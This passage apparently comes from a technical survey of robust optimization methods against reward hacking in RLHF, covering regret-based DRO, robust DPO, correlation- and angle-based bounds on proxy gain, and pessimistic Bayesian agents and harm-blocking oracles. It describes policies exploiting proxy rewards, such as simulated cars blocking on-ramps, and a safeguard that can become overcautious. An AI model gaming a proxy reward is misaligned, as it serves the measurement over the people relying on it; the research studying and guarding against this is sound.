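Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the opponent one budget for all the responses to a prompt. The opponent may change their scores by a total of at most δ. If the language model gives response i with probability π(i), the most damaging change spends the whole budget on the likeliest response. The worst-case average score is therefore

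Σ π(i)r(i) − δ max π(i).

A model trained to maximise this worst-case score spreads its output over several responses. Wang and colleagues consider the rule too pessimistic, because it can ignore the scores altogether when the budget is large. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the model's average score and the best achievable average under the same altered scores. The opponent then raises the score of a promising response that the model rarely gives. A low-scoring response would need a large increase to become the best, so the model can usually ignore it.

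The two rules lead to these probabilities for three responses that score 2, 1 and 0:

| Budget δ | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58%, 33%, 8% |

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with each method and compared the highest scores it reached under a separate gold reward model. The regret method reached 1.43, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and the worst-case-value method reached only 0.79. In this comparison, pessimism helped only when it was applied to regret instead of value. The regret method also approaches giving every possible response equal probability as the budget grows. In the theory, the possible responses include every string of tokens up to some length, so a model that gave them equal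 probability would write nonsense.

### Doubt about whose preferences the data contain

The same methods can address doubt about the human comparisons. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) modifies DPO to minimise the loss under the worst distribution of comparisons near the observed one. The paper defines "near" by KL divergence in one version and by Wasserstein distance in another.

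The KL version gives more weight to comparisons that the model predicts badly. Suppose 90% of comparisons come from users for whom the average loss is 0.3 and 10% from users for whom it is 1.5. If the opponent's penalty is 0.5 per unit of divergence and it can change only the mix of groups, the smaller group's weight rises from 10% to 55%, so errors on that group raise the training loss much more. The Wasserstein version can also replace comparisons with similar ones that nobody made.

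*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) extends this work to online training. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares these methods to robust control, where engineers guard against errors in their model of how a system responds. *TPO* (2026) argues that earlier methods lack a single objective that covers changes in the mix of user groups, in their prompts and in their preferences for a given prompt. It proposes an ambiguity set with a level for each kind of change.

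These methods suit a company that trains on one population of users and serves another. They do much less to correct a bias that all groups share, such as a preference for longer answers. Mislabelled comparisons tend to have high losses, so the KL version can increase their influence.

### A bound from an assumed correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define the set by the relation between the proxy and the true reward. They assume that the two rewards have a known correlation ρ in the situations and actions that a base policy (some existing way of behaving) produces. In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when the cars drive as people do. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes the cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while everyone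 else waits.

To see what a correlation guarantees, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then

true reward = ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × remainder,

where the remainder has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy but is otherwise unknown. Suppose training raises the average proxy by g. Let d² be the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, C − 1 in the notation used earlier for selecting responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average remainder can fall by at most √(d² − g²), so

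true gain ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(d² − g²).

This is the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derived it by a longer route in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved the slightly weaker bound (g − √(1 − ρ²) × d)/ρ. Both bounds guarantee an improvement under the same condition, g/d > √(1 − ρ²).

For best-of-N with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the bound gives these results, in standard deviations:

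| N | Proxy gain | True gain if the noise is normal | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | −10.7 |

The guarantee peaks at about N = 5 and turns negative at N = 22. The large negative figure is possible because the overall correlation can still be 0.8 when the highest-scoring responses are disastrous but rare enough.

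Like the chi-squared guarantee for selecting responses, this bound covers abrupt breaks, and developers can estimate the correlation from ordinary behaviour. But the estimate can be too high if the sample happens to contain none of the rare disasters. The bound also requires the new policy to do only things that the base policy sometimes does. Otherwise the divergence is infinite and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

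#### Tests in simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training penalty proportional to d. They calculate d from the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the actions alone. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time changed the actions only a little but eventually moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

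The table shows the true reward from different ways of training. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model provided the true reward.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
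| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The occupancy penalty prevented severe failures in every environment. It recovered most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but little in the pandemic simulation. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe.

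Liu and colleagues instead trained policies on the exact worst case. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true rewards. The worst-case improvement is not surprising, since they trained for it. They also found that the earlier implementation still entered situations that the base policy never visited, because it estimated the occupancy measure poorly. Training the estimator for longer reduced this.

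Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the correlation. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one that produced the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They also tested a smaller set of possible rewards, limited to weighted sums of known features. This improved the worst case within that set, but the advantage declined when the true reward depended on features the designers had left out.

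### Stopping at an assumed angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the relation between proxy and target with an angle instead of a correlation. They treat a reward as a vector with one entry for each combination of situation and action. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of this vector with the policy's occupancy measure, so training on the proxy moves the occupancy measure in the proxy's direction. Eventually the occupancy measure reaches a limit on what any policy can do, and training continues along that limit, in a direction less closely aligned with the proxy.

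Suppose a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward makes an angle φ + θ with the step, so the step lowers the true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°. Developers can avoid this by stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from a step straight towards the proxy. If θ is 30°, for example, they would stop when the gain falls below half that of a straight step.

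Laidlaw and colleagues' condition has the same form, because √(1 − ρ²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is ρ. But their correlation weights each situation by how often the base policy reaches it, and the angle doesn't, so a large error in a situation that almost never occurs can widen the angle while hardly affecting the correlation. Developers who estimate the angle from ordinary behaviour may therefore set it too low.

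Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 situations. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The experimenters knew the exact angle because they had constructed the proxies. If developers set θ too low, the rule may not prevent the fall, whereas setting it too high only stops training earlier than necessary.

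### Pessimism over hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the worst case to whole models of the world. Their idealised agent has a prior over a list of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and maximises its reward under the worst of them. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if the share is large enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any event in a broad class. For each such event, the list includes a pessimistic model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, observations fit this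 model exactly as well as they fit the truth. The argument again assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is on the list, and the chance of failure is at most the excluded share divided by the pessimistic model's prior probability. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 5% means excluding no more than one part in 20 million of the posterior. The calculations are intractable in general, and the guarantee covers harmless new events as well as catastrophes.

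*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set to decide whether to block an action. The method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts serves as an upper bound on the real probability. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the true theory is among the hypotheses and α is less than δ times its prior probability. In their test, an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden settings, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With equal prior probabilities, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005. The safeguard blocked almost every action when α was close to zero and allowed frequent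 explosions when α was close to one. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list controlling excessive caution as an open problem.

### How large the set should be

A Wasserstein set of radius zero contains only the observed distribution, so the decision maker averages over the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that with a large enough radius, only the worst possible outcome counts. Developers could choose a radius in between by testing on held-out data, but such a test can't show how large the set must be to cover a failure that the data don't contain.

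The company with the fitted line has this problem. Its past options show a correlation of 0.71 between proxy and target. A KL set around those data excludes the break at 6, because none of the past options is likely to have had such a high proxy value. The set of all relations with a correlation of 0.71 includes the break, but it also includes relations that fail at much lower proxy values. With this larger set, the company is guaranteed to improve on an average option only if it chooses at random from at least the top 21% of options by proxy value. On the fitted line, the top 21% are worth 0.69 on average, less than half the 1.5 available from the option at V = 3.

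The company can reduce the set by excluding relations that its 1,000 observations contradict. If the target dropped to zero at a proxy value of 2, for instance, about 23 observations would lie an average of 1.2 below the line, and the company would notice. So it can safely use options well inside the range of its data. But almost none of its observations lie above 3, so it can't tell whether the relation breaks there. If the company keeps the break in the set and the line continues, it chooses an option worth 1.5 when it could have had one worth 3.0. If it leaves the break out and the line does break, it chooses an option worth zero.
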